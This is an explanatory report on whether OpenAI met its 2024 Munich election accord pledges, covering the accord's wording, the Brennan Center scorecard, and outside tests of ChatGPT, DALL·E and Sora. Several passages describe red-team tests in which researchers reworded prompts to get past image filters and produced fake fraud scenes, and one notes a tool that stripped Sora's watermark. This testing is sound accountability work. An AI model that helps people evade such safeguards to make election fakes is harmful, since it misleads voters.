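# Did OpenAI Keep Its 2024 Munich Election Accord Pledges? The Assessments and Their Evidence

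## What OpenAI promised at Munich and how it could be judged

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections is a voluntary pact that 20 technology companies announced on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political leaders and security officials. One was OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E 3. Seven more companies joined later. The signatories promised to take eight steps by the end of 2024 against AI-generated fakes that mislead voters.

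A year after the signing, the Brennan Center (2025), a US law and policy institute, drew up the only company-by-company scorecard and rated OpenAI as having met all eight commitments. But the scorecard relied on OpenAI's own account of what it had done, and the commitments were worded so loosely that a company could keep most of them without doing much.

### What the companies signed

Fakes of the kind the accord targets were already circulating when it was signed. The Associated Press (AP) report on the signing, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024), described AI-generated recordings in which a liberal Slovak candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote, and robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

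The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive AI election content as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that fake or alter how a candidate, election official or other key figure in an election looks, sounds or acts, or that give voters false information about when, where or how they can lawfully vote. The signatories committed to eight steps against this material "through 2024".

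| No. | The commitment in plain words | Wording that loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Develop and use technology that identifies AI-made media or certifies where media came from | "working toward", "as appropriate", "could include" |
| 2 | Assess the company's own models for the risk that people use them to make deceptive AI election content | None, though it covers only "models in scope" |
| 3 | Look for such content on the company's own distribution platforms | "seeking to", "might include" |
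| 4 | Deal with what it finds there | "seeking to appropriately address", "may include" |
| 5 | Share best practices with other companies, and perhaps tools and technical signals | "exploring pathways" |
| 6 | Tell the public how the company deals with such content | "for instance" |
| 7 | Keep talking to civil society groups, academics and other experts | "continuing to engage" |
| 8 | Support public awareness and resilience | "supporting efforts", "for instance" |

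The promises ran for ten and a half months, through the US presidential election in November and until the end of 2024. Nothing OpenAI did or dropped in 2025 or later can show whether it kept them.

OpenAI was already doing much of this before the accord. In a plan dated 15 January 2024, a month before Munich, OpenAI (2024) announced signed origin records for DALL·E 3 images, a tool for recognising those images, and an arrangement for ChatGPT to direct US voters with practical questions to CanIVote.org. The plan also mentioned red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a model for harmful behaviour before release. A company can promise to continue what it already does, but OpenAI would probably have done much of the work it later reported under the accord anyway, so even full compliance is weak evidence that the accord changed anything at OpenAI.

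The accord sets seven goals as well as its eight numbered commitments. One goal is prevention, meaning reasonable precautions to limit the risk of people generating deceptive election content, but none of the commitments clearly requires this. Commitment 1 covers recognising AI media once it exists, and commitment 2 mentions better controls only as the purpose of assessing models. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) summarises commitment 1 as developing technology to prevent the creation of such content, which goes further than what the signatories wrote. The gap matters for OpenAI in particular because refusing to depict real politicians is about the most obvious safeguard for an image generator, and no commitment specifically covers it.

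### Provenance, watermarks and detection

Commitment 1 relies on a few techniques that come up in nearly every assessment of OpenAI. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency NIST, separates methods that record provenance from methods that try to detect AI-made content afterwards. Provenance is information about where media came from and how it was made.

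One way to record an image's origin is in metadata, which is information stored in the same file as the image. OpenAI adopted the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. When DALL·E 3 produced an image, OpenAI's software attached a cryptographically signed record of the image's origin, so that anyone with the right software could check who had issued the record and whether it was intact. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images*, such a record can include the tool that created the file and the time of creation. But the record is stored separately from the image's pixels, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* lists uploads, downloads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots as things that can destroy it. The Brennan Center (2024) called C2PA marks trivially easy to remove in seconds.

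A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound of the media itself that software can detect but people don't notice. It can survive some of the edits that remove metadata. Senator Mark Warner asked the accord's signatories what they were doing. In a May 2024 reply, Anna Makanju (2024), OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI had added an audio watermark to Voice Engine, its voice-copying model, and was otherwise still experimenting. OpenAI introduced invisible watermarks for its images after the accord had expired. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, described OpenAI as combining C2PA metadata with Google's SynthID watermark, and noted OpenAI's warning that a determined person can strip both.

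A detection classifier is a model that estimates how likely it is that AI made an image, without needing a label. OpenAI's version estimated only whether DALL·E 3 had made the image. Makanju wrote that in OpenAI's internal tests it was highly accurate at separating DALL·E 3 images from images not made by AI, and that it coped with compression, cropping and changes in saturation. Other edits could reduce its performance, and it was less reliable at telling DALL·E 3 images from those of rival models. OpenAI was taking applications from outside testers at that point, so an ordinary voter could not have used it to check a suspicious picture.

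All of these tools can help show that an image came from OpenAI, but an image without a mark may be a photograph, a fake from another company's model, or an OpenAI image that has lost its label. NIST concluded that no technique is a comprehensive solution on its own, and the signatories acknowledged much the same in the accord.

### How hard the promises were to break

Under commitment 3, a company that looked for fakes on its platform and missed every one would still have been "seeking to detect" them. Under commitment 1, companies were only "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI media, so one that had attached none by December could say it was still working on it. OpenAI did attach metadata to its DALL·E 3 images, so it needed that defense less than some companies did. The signatories also agreed to manage the risks in line with their own policies and practices,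 so each company set much of its own standard.

Commitment 2 is different because a company either assesses a model or doesn't. One that released an image generator to the public without ever examining how people might use it for election fakes would have broken the commitment. But the signatories did not have to follow any method or publish any results, so a company could break commitment 2 without outsiders finding out.

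Commitment 8 would have been hard for a company of any size to fail. Companies had to support "efforts to foster public awareness", for example through education campaigns, contextual tools or help for other organisations. One modest grant would have been enough, and arguably so would a web page. By the time OpenAI wrote to Warner, it had launched a fund with Microsoft for training in AI literacy, which was probably enough to meet the commitment.

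The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) takes these differences into account too. According to its appendix on method, staff applied more scrutiny where the accord's text was binding ("by sharing best practices") and less where it only gave examples ("this might include"). That is a fair way to read the accord, but it means that "commitment met" required less on some lines of the scorecard than on others.

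### What fell outside

The definition covers audio, video and images but not text, an odd omission given that the maker of ChatGPT signed the accord. If ChatGPT had told a voter in writing that the polls closed two hours later than they did, the answer would not have counted as deceptive AI election content. Nor would a fake news article, or a batch of invented comments for an influence operation (a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it). The Brennan Center objected to the omission in 2024 because people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation. Inaccurate answers from ChatGPT may well have mattered more to voters than deceptive images, but they cannot by themselves show that OpenAI broke the accord.

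The signatories also excluded models and demos meant for research, and products mainly for business customers. The accord clearly covered DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. It probably did not cover Voice Engine, which OpenAI had released only as a limited research preview when it wrote to Warner, even though some of the best-known fakes of the period used cloned voices. The API, through which OpenAI sells other developers access to its models, is harder to classify because those developers may build public products with it.

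Commitments 3 and 4 apply to content on a company's own "online distribution platforms". This suits Meta, TikTok or X, but OpenAI ran no social network in 2024. The nearest thing in Makanju's letter is the GPT store, where users could find custom versions of ChatGPT built by other users and report those that broke the rules. A fake made with DALL·E 3 would do its damage on another company's platform, where OpenAI had not promised to look for it or act on it. The launch press release, the AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), adds that the commitments apply "where they are relevant" to each company's services. On a literal reading, then, two of the eight commitments required almost nothing of OpenAI, though the Brennan Center rated it on both.

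### No one to check, and the case for signing anyway

The accord set no metrics for judging whether a company had done enough and no penalties for falling short. Reporting was voluntary, and companies could leave their entries blank in the AI Elections Accord's collective *Progress Update*, which covers February to September 2024. The accord also gave auditors no access and civil society groups no seat, which the Brennan Center later called a critical flaw. The Munich Security Conference coordinated and supported the signatories and organised events for them, but its role did not include inspecting their work.

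Critics noticed most of this the day the accord was announced. O'Brien and Swenson called it "largely symbolic" and pointed out that the companies were not committing to ban or remove deepfakes. The advocacy group Free Press went further, dismissing the pact as more empty promises in the subtitle of its statement, *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024). It cited the 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had scrapped between them in the year to November 2023, weakening their protections for elections and users. That is a good reason to distrust pledges from social media companies, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI, which had no such record to retreat from.

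The reaction in Congress was warmer but came with conditions. In a joint statement, *Statement of U.S. Sens. Mark R. Warner and Lindsey Graham on Support* (2024), Warner, a Democrat, and Graham, a Republican, called the accord "a constructive step forward" and said they would continue to hold the industry accountable. Senator Brian Schatz also welcomed it but wanted a law requiring labels on all AI-generated content, according to Nextgov's *Tech companies vow to fight deepfake election content* (2024).

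The Brennan Center gave the most practical response, asking each company to publish monthly reports. The reports would include the results of risk assessments, the number of staff working full time on identifying AI material, the amount of AI content removed, and how often the company blocked users from creating election-related content. For OpenAI, the useful parts would have been the risk assessments, which would have let outsiders check commitment 2, and the blocking figures, which would have shown how often people tried to misuse its tools.

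The loose text has a decent defence. O'Brien and Swenson thought the vagueness and the lack of binding requirements had probably helped win over such a varied group of companies, and Meta's Nick Clegg told them that nobody was trying to "impose a straitjacket on everybody". X signed, which surprised observers given how far Elon Musk had cut its moderation teams. Speed also mattered, since several countries had already voted by mid-February and negotiating audits and metrics would presumably have used up more of the year. However, the image generator Midjourney did not join, even though the pact demanded so little.

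Later events lend the defence some support, since they suggest that a senator and civil society groups still saw value in the accord. In a March 2026 letter, Sen. Mark Warner called the accord and similar voluntary efforts imperfect, but counted them among the only meaningful interventions available before that year's midterm elections (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026). Three months later, 24 civil society groups signed Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), which asks companies to commit, or recommit, to the accord's eight steps and to publish information on how they carry them out.

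### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether OpenAI kept its pledges can mean at least three quite different things, as the metadata on DALL·E 3 images shows. The first is whether OpenAI acted, in this case by attaching the metadata. The second is whether the action worked, so that someone who saw the image on a social network could still find out where it came from. The third is whether elections were protected, meaning that fewer voters ended up believing something false.

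The accord is almost entirely about whether OpenAI acted, which the company's own reports can partly show, if one trusts them. To learn whether a safeguard worked, somebody outside the company has to try to get past it, and OpenAI could have kept every commitment even if the test went badly. Whether elections were protected depends on much that OpenAI did not control, including what other companies' tools allowed and how many people tried to deceive voters. An election free of damaging fakes would therefore be little evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could have kept its commitments even if another company's model produced a damaging fake.

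## Scorecards based on what OpenAI reported about itself

OpenAI described its work under the accord in writing three times: in Makanju's letter to Senator Warner of 29 May 2024, in an entry on the accord's website that September, and in an email to the Brennan Center on 16 January 2025. The Brennan Center's perfect score for OpenAI is based entirely on those three documents and the web pages they linked to. They are decent evidence that OpenAI did several useful things, but much weaker evidence that it met commitments 2 and 3, where it got full marks for work that had little to do with election fakes.

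### What OpenAI reported

Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories on 14 May 2024. He asked each company nine questions about origin labels, public education, help for journalists and election officials, detection tools, and ways for victims of impersonation to complain (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments*, 2024). He did not ask whether companies had tested their own models for election risks (commitment 2), and OpenAI did not mention such testing.

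Makanju replied five days after the deadline. Besides the work on provenance, she described roundtables with civil society groups and academics, and meetings with policymakers and election officials in Europe, India, South Korea and Mexico. She also said that International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, would use money from the fund with Microsoft to train election authorities, journalists and civil society groups. The Partnership on AI would use its grant to develop its guidance on synthetic media, and an affiliate of AARP, the US organisation for older people, would use its grant to teach Americans over 50 the basics of AI.

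Makanju did not answer Warner's questions about whether companies that build on a signatory's models must also attach origin labels, or how many people its education work had reached. Warner had also asked how victims of impersonation could report it. The only channel she mentioned was the one in the GPT store, which would not help a candidate whose face appeared in a DALL·E 3 image on Facebook.

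The accord's website then gave companies the option of publishing a progress update. Some signatories did, which was the only time they reported progress. The Brennan Center said that fewer than half of the companies took part, but its own scorecard lists entries from 14 of the 27, just over half, and the AI Elections Accord page has entries from the same 14.

In its three-paragraph entry, OpenAI said it had extended C2PA metadata to images that DALL·E 3 made or edited through the API as well as in ChatGPT, and had trained its systems to refuse requests for images of real people. It put the fund with Microsoft at $2 million. It also said it had endorsed several bills, including the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates in political advertising. The entry again contained nothing about assessing models for election risks,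 and no figures on enforcement.

The last report was a reply to the Brennan Center, which wrote to the accord's signatories on 18 December 2024 to ask for an update. It also asked companies that had signed the White House's 2023 voluntary AI commitments, a separate and broader set of safety promises, to report on those, and it requested an answer on each numbered commitment. The Brennan Center (2025) published OpenAI's reply along with the other companies' emails. OpenAI answered each White House commitment, with a long list of activities that included bug bounties and a clean-energy hackathon. Its response on the accord was much shorter. OpenAI referred to its other answers and summarised two updates to its elections blog, with its own counts of refused image requests and redirected voters and a few lines on influence operations. Those counts were the first usage figures in any of the three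 reports.

### How the ratings worked

Brennan Center staff rated each report separately on each commitment. According to the center's appendix, a company had to claim specific actions across the full breadth of a commitment to get "met", which in practice meant covering most of the accord's examples. Companies that cited broad initiatives without enough detail got "partially met". Staff assumed good faith and did not check any claims against outside evidence.

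The scorecard also used "not met" for commitments that a company did not mention. Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5% went to companies that filed no report, and the other 34.5% went to companies that filed one but did not address the commitment in question. So none of these ratings was based on a finding that a company broke a promise. They show only that companies did not report on the commitments, which is still worth knowing because the companies had promised transparency.

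The composite score then took the best of a company's three ratings on each commitment. This makes sense in cases like commitment 4, where OpenAI's email was rated only "partially met" because it did not mention a content policy that OpenAI had already described twice. But a generous rating of any one report carries into the composite, while a harsh one is dropped if another report did better. Companies that reported more often also had more chances to score well. OpenAI was one of six that answered all three requests, whereas X answered only Warner.

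The table gives OpenAI's ratings from the Brennan Center scorecard. The 2024 column is a recalculation that uses the better of OpenAI's two reports that year and leaves out the email.

| Commitment | Letter to Warner, May 2024 | Progress update, Sept 2024 | Email, Jan 2025 | Best of 2024 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify AI media | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Assess models | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met | Met |
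| 3. Look for fakes on platforms | Partial | Partial | Met | Partial | Met |
| 4. Deal with fakes found | Met | Met | Partial | Met | Met |
| 5. Share with other companies | Met | Partial | Met | Met | Met |
| 6. Tell the public | Partial | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 7. Talk to outside experts | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 8. Support public awareness | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Only Google matched OpenAI's composite of eight out of eight. Here is how they compare with some other large signatories.

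| Company | Met | Partial | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, composite | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, composite | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta, composite | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| TikTok, composite | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Microsoft, composite | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| X, composite | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenAI, 2024 reports only | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Without the email, OpenAI drops from a tie for first to a tie with Microsoft, slightly behind Meta and TikTok. None of the other companies in the table moves if their emails are left out. Google earned all eight of its "met" ratings with its letter to Warner alone.

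Work that OpenAI did in 2024 counts towards its pledges even if OpenAI did not describe it until January 2025, after the elections were over. The email's content, rather than its date, should therefore determine whether it is evidence that OpenAI had kept commitments 2 and 3.

### The two ratings that the email changed

For commitment 2, it mostly did not. OpenAI described its red-teaming under the White House heading and did not mention elections there. Outside experts had helped it find risks in cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and "societal harms". More than 70 of them had worked on GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities, had also assessed its advanced models. DALL·E 3 was the model that mattered most for election fakes, but the only risk OpenAI named from testing it was that images might help someone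 develop or spread chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

This is respectable safety work, but commitment 2 is about the risk of deceptive AI election content. Google gave a more relevant answer in its email, reporting ongoing red-teaming of its main models for election-related misuse and of the election questions that its chatbot Gemini would answer. The Brennan Center was also stricter with Meta, which reported "extensive" red-teaming in its progress update but was rated "partially met" because it gave no examples concerning election fakes. OpenAI gave more detail than Meta, but none of it was about elections either.

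OpenAI may well have tested DALL·E 3 for election misuse. Its January 2024 plan had mentioned red-teaming, and the email linked to the DALL·E 3 system card, a published report on the model's risks and safeguards. Brennan Center staff could follow such links, although their notes on OpenAI mention no election test. "Partially met" would have been a fairer rating based on what OpenAI put in its three reports. The evidence leaves commitment 2 unproven but falls far short of showing that OpenAI broke it.

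OpenAI's rating on commitment 3 rose even though its evidence became less relevant. In its first two reports, the letter and the progress update, OpenAI cited its detection classifier, a tool for recognising AI images, and got "partially met" both times. The Brennan Center objected that the classifier was not yet in use at the time of the letter, and that the progress update lacked specifics about detecting election fakes. OpenAI then got "met" for an email that cited responsible disclosure of sensitive vulnerabilities and automatic refusal of prompts that break the rules. Disclosing vulnerabilities has nothing to do with finding fakes that are already circulating. Refusing prompts may stop people from making fakes, which is arguably more useful, but it isn't what the signatories promised under commitment 3.

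"Not applicable" might have been the better rating for OpenAI on commitment 3. The Brennan Center used it when a company could not reasonably have fulfilled a commitment because of its products, and gave it to the chip designer Arm on commitment 3. OpenAI ran no social network, though its GPT store makes its case less clear than Arm's. If OpenAI had been rated "partially met" on commitment 2 and "not applicable" on commitment 3, it would have met six of the seven commitments that applied to it, still one of the better results in the scorecard.

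Some of the remaining evidence adds little. OpenAI cited the audio watermark in Voice Engine in all three reports, and the Brennan Center listed it each time under commitment 1. The accord probably did not cover Voice Engine, which was still a research preview, but the metadata on DALL·E 3 images was enough for commitment 1 without it. Under commitment 5, Brennan Center staff credited OpenAI with being a "UN General Assembly member", although only countries can be members. OpenAI had said that its leaders hosted a day of events during the Assembly in September 2024.

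Another scorecard, for the White House commitments, suggests that OpenAI's high ranking is not just a quirk of the Brennan Center's method. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies against a detailed rubric, using public evidence from the companies instead of replies to a questionnaire. OpenAI came first with about 83%, while the average was little more than half. This method is stronger, and the result supports the view that OpenAI documented its safety work better than most of its competitors. But the White House commitments are mainly about things like security testing and protecting unreleased models, so the result can't fill the gap on election risks, and this study also depended on what companies chose to disclose.

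### What other observers made of the follow-through

Critics were impatient well before the scorecard. In CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024), published three months after the signing, Warner said it was time for the companies to "show us the beef". Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, said the larger problem was accountability for what the companies were doing and how well it worked.

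One complaint in the article was specifically about OpenAI's usage policy, which barred outside researchers from deliberately getting around the company's safeguards unless OpenAI supported the work. OpenAI had a network of outside testers, but they had to apply to join and OpenAI set the rules. More than 350 people from industry, academia and the media had signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research of this kind. The policy didn't breach the accord, which didn't require OpenAI to open its models to independent testing. But with no auditor in place, independent testing was the obvious substitute, and the policy made it harder.

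The same article contains a point in OpenAI's favour that its scorecard entry leaves out. OpenAI was restricting Sora, its video generator, to red-teamers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he did not expect to release it before the US election. The company released it in December 2024. Withholding a tool that makes realistic video until after the election was probably a stronger precaution than any step OpenAI said it would take to label the videos. None of the commitments required it, and the Brennan Center mentions Sora only in connection with metadata.

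Warner published the replies he had received on 7 August 2024, along with his own assessment of the signatories as a group, which did not single out OpenAI. In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024), he welcomed the companies' policies and testing but found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" on enforcing those policies. He was disappointed that few companies gave users clear ways to report impersonation, and he wanted much better sharing of information about harmful AI content.

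Most of Warner's criticism fits OpenAI's letter. Makanju listed what OpenAI prohibited but did not say how many people enforced the rules or how often they acted. The GPT store's reporting tool was a weak answer on impersonation. Warner also complained that companies had done too little with local media, civic institutions and election officials. OpenAI had a partial defence here because it was paying for training for these groups, though through an international body and with most of the work still to come.

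The Brennan Center concluded that, whatever a company's rating, voluntary commitments were no substitute for enforceable regulation. It recommended that any future accord specify in more detail what companies should report and how outsiders could verify it. Under its proposal, signatories would pay into a common fund for independent audits, overseen by a board of experts from universities and civil society. Civil society groups would help write the accord and regularly evaluate the companies, while journalists and academics would keep up public pressure. For OpenAI, the audit would have made the biggest difference, because an auditor could have asked to see the election tests of DALL·E 3.

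### After the accord expired

The commitments lapsed at the end of 2024, but the signatories' joint reporting had stopped in September, before the US election. In June 2026, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections, which suggests that the signatories had not formally renewed it.

Warner (2026) returned to the subject that March with letters to 17 companies, including OpenAI. He set out what he wanted before the 2026 midterms but did not assess how the companies had performed in 2024. Several of his requests concerned questions that OpenAI had left open two years earlier. He wanted companies that make AI models to give victims of impersonation a clear way to report it, and to require businesses that resell or repackage their tools to attach origin labels. He also asked for prominent visible watermarks, and for rapid-response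 channels through which news organisations and civil society groups could use a company's detection tools to check suspicious media. In 2024 OpenAI had offered its classifier only to selected testers.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced its plans for the midterms, including work against deepfakes. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* described the plans as building on the companies' 2024 commitments.

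## Outside tests of OpenAI's image tools and chatbot

On 8 November 2024, three days after the US election, OpenAI published figures on its election safeguards. It estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before Election Day. About 1 million ChatGPT responses in the same month directed people to CanIVote.org. On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million responses encouraged people who asked about results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters.

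These numbers are strong evidence that the safeguards were in use, but a count of refusals doesn't show how many requests got through. If ChatGPT refused 99% of requests for images of those five politicians, about 2,500 succeeded. If it refused 90%, nearly 28,000 did. OpenAI's rule covered images of real people whatever the purpose, so the 250,000 refusals presumably include requests for jokes and birthday cards, and one persistent user could account for dozens of them. The CanIVote.org figure is similarly limited because OpenAI did not say how many voting questions ChatGPT answered without the link. Estimating a failure rate requires submitting a fixed set of requests and recording the responses.

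### Fake candidates and fake fraud

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group known as CCDH, tested four image generators in February 2024, the month the accord was signed. Its results are therefore a baseline and provide little evidence of what OpenAI did under the accord. Researchers wrote 40 prompts about the US election. Half asked for Trump or Biden in compromising situations, and half for scenes that could pass as evidence of voting fraud or voter intimidation. The researchers tried each prompt on all four generators, first as written and then in up to five reworded versions. They recorded a failure if either round produced an image that at least two of three researchers considered realistic and misleading.

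| Image generator | Failure rate, all prompts | Candidates | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | 28% | 0% | 55% |
| DreamStudio | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 38% | 0% | 75% |
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |

(DreamStudio's rate for candidates follows from its other two rates.)

OpenAI had the lowest failure rate overall. ChatGPT Plus blocked every image of a candidate and was the only tool that produced nothing realistic from the original prompts. But when the researchers reworded their prompts, they got convincing images of fraud or intimidation more than half the time. OpenAI's content policy at the time ruled out images of both politicians and ballot boxes, but the filter evidently enforced the rule on politicians much better. That may be because an anonymous person tampering with ballots has no name or famous face for a filter to detect.

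The voting column reflects image quality as well as safeguards. DreamStudio rarely refused a prompt, but it did comparatively well because many of its images had obvious errors. Signing the accord didn't go with better results. Microsoft signed, but its tool failed more often on voting images than Midjourney, which didn't sign.

OpenAI's weakness on fraud images mattered less for the accord than it might seem, because the accord's definition of deceptive content probably covers a picture of a polling station with a false "closed" sign but not one of an invented stranger stuffing a ballot box.

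The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) retested ChatGPT and Midjourney in June 2024, when the accord was in force, for *AI election misinformation* (2024). Its researchers tried to make misleading images of Biden, Trump and four European leaders. ChatGPT's safeguards failed 3.3% of the time and Midjourney's 40%. This is the most useful outside test of OpenAI from the accord period, and it supports the company's claim that ChatGPT refused to depict politicians. But CCDH did not repeat its earlier prompts about fraud, where OpenAI's safeguards had been weaker, so the second test can't show whether OpenAI had fixed them before November.

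NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found a similar ranking using prompts based on 20 false news stories. DALL·E produced images for 2 of them, Midjourney for 9 and X's Grok for 16. With only 20 prompts, the exact rates are imprecise, but the gap between DALL·E and Grok is too wide to be due to chance.

### Whether OpenAI ran such tests itself

OpenAI's three reports do not prove that the company had assessed its own models for this kind of misuse, as commitment 2 required. Its elections page is more relevant. In January 2024, OpenAI wrote on that page that misleading deepfakes and chatbots impersonating candidates were among the abuses it was trying to anticipate. On 31 October 2024, five days before the US vote, it added that its teams were "actively testing the safeguards" they had put in place over the past year.

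The October statement makes it more likely that OpenAI kept commitment 2, but it is a self-report that includes no method or result. Checking whether a filter works is also narrower than assessing what a model could do for someone who wants to deceive voters. CCDH published its prompts, scoring rules and failure rates for four products after 160 test runs. OpenAI could have published something similar about DALL·E 3 with little effort, and that would have settled most of the argument over this commitment.

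### Answers to voters' questions

The accord didn't cover text, so a wrong answer from ChatGPT about a registration deadline was a product fault rather than a broken pledge, though it could keep someone from voting.

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, tested GPT-4 and four rival models in January 2024. It gathered more than 40 election officials, journalists and other experts to ask the models questions that a voter might ask. According to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*, the questions concerned specific places the testers knew and were not meant to trick the models. Teams of two to six people then voted on whether each answer was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased.

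On the 26 questions that the teams rated for every model, majorities judged half of the 130 answers inaccurate. GPT-4 did much better than the rest, with five of its answers (19%) judged inaccurate and four (15%) judged harmful, for example because they could interfere with someone's right to vote. It left out important information about as often as the other models. The testers could see which company's model had written each answer, which may have influenced their votes.

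In mid-March, a month after the signing, Proof News put the same questions to the same models and checked the answers itself. Across all five models, 52% of answers were inaccurate, compared with 51% in January. None of the models, including GPT-4, mentioned that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign hats at the polls. Proof News also wrote in *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* that OpenAI's chatbot did not consistently send users to voter-information sites, although the company had promised it would.

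That last finding is weak evidence about OpenAI's promise, because Proof News ran both tests through the API and the promise was about ChatGPT. A voter using ChatGPT might have got the CanIVote.org link where the testers got none, and OpenAI's figure of 1 million suggests that many did by the autumn. But Proof News's complaint about the API was fair, because other companies build chatbots on it and their users may never learn whose model they are using.

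Recent models are good at rejecting election myths but still get basic facts wrong. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on misleading election claims. No model affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time. Two months later, on the eve of the US midterms, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. The review found errors in basic information at rates as high as 48%, but that is the highest rate across several chatbots and may not be ChatGPT's.

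### Could anyone tell that an image came from OpenAI?

OpenAI's provenance work was its strongest claim to have met commitment 1. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (OpenAI, 2024) reports accuracy figures for an early version of the company's detection classifier. In internal tests, the classifier recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that weren't made by AI. It also flagged 5–10% of images from other companies' models.

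Those are good results, but when most pictures are genuine, even a small error rate can make many of the alarms false. Suppose a newsroom checked 10,000 pictures, of which 100 came from DALL·E 3 and the rest were ordinary photographs. The classifier would catch about 98 of the fakes and could wrongly flag up to 50 photographs, so as many as a third of its alarms would be false. It would also miss at least 90% of fakes from other models, which it was not designed to recognise.

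OpenAI built the classifier partly to make up for the weakness of metadata. In a March 2024 case study for the Partnership on AI (2024), OpenAI wrote that metadata helps ordinary viewers only if their browser or platform supports it, and that few did. It hoped a classifier would still work after simple changes to an image. But the public could not use the classifier in 2024 and had to rely on platforms to preserve and display the metadata.

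Later audits suggest that platforms often neither preserve C2PA metadata nor label AI-generated content. In October 2025, journalists made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried the metadata and posted it on eight social platforms. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), all eight stripped the metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

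The publication Indicator ran a larger test that same month, with 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

OpenAI did fairly well in the second audit. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC (2026), the body that sets technical standards for news media. Pinterest could read OpenAI's simpler version of the C2PA record but not Google's. Instagram seemed to ignore C2PA records and look only for an older kind of tag, which Meta's own tools used. IPTC recommended that AI companies attach both, an easy step that would have helped Instagram recognise OpenAI's images.

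None of these audits dates from 2024, but every platform except Instagram improved between Indicator's two rounds, so labeling was probably no better while the accord was in effect. OpenAI attached metadata to DALL·E 3 images, as it had said it would, but most people who saw those images on social media probably never learned where they came from. The platforms, some of them run by companies that signed the same accord, are responsible for much of that failure, but not all of it. In May 2024 OpenAI said it would add C2PA metadata to Sora once the model launched broadly, yet the Post reported that the version for software developers added neither metadata nor a visible watermark.

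### Which safeguards outlasted the accord

What OpenAI did after 2024 can't break its pledges, but it does show which precautions the company considered worth keeping.

Of OpenAI's safeguards, its image rules had tested best, but the company loosened them in 2025. That October, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center got ChatGPT to depict about half of the public figures they tried, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). Among them were Vance and Harris, two of the five politicians whose images ChatGPT had refused to make a year earlier. The Tow Center found Sora much more restrictive.

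OpenAI released Sora 2, a new version of its video generator, as a free phone app on 30 September 2025. *OpenAI’s Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reported that NewsGuard analysts got realistic videos for 16 of 20 false claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Three were false claims of fraud in Moldova's election that September. The analysts left out claims about named officials because OpenAI said Sora would refuse to depict public figures, so the 80% rate can't be compared with ChatGPT's 3.3% on politicians in 2024. The result looks more like the earlier problem with fraud images, but in video. A free online tool removed Sora's visible watermark in about four minutes.

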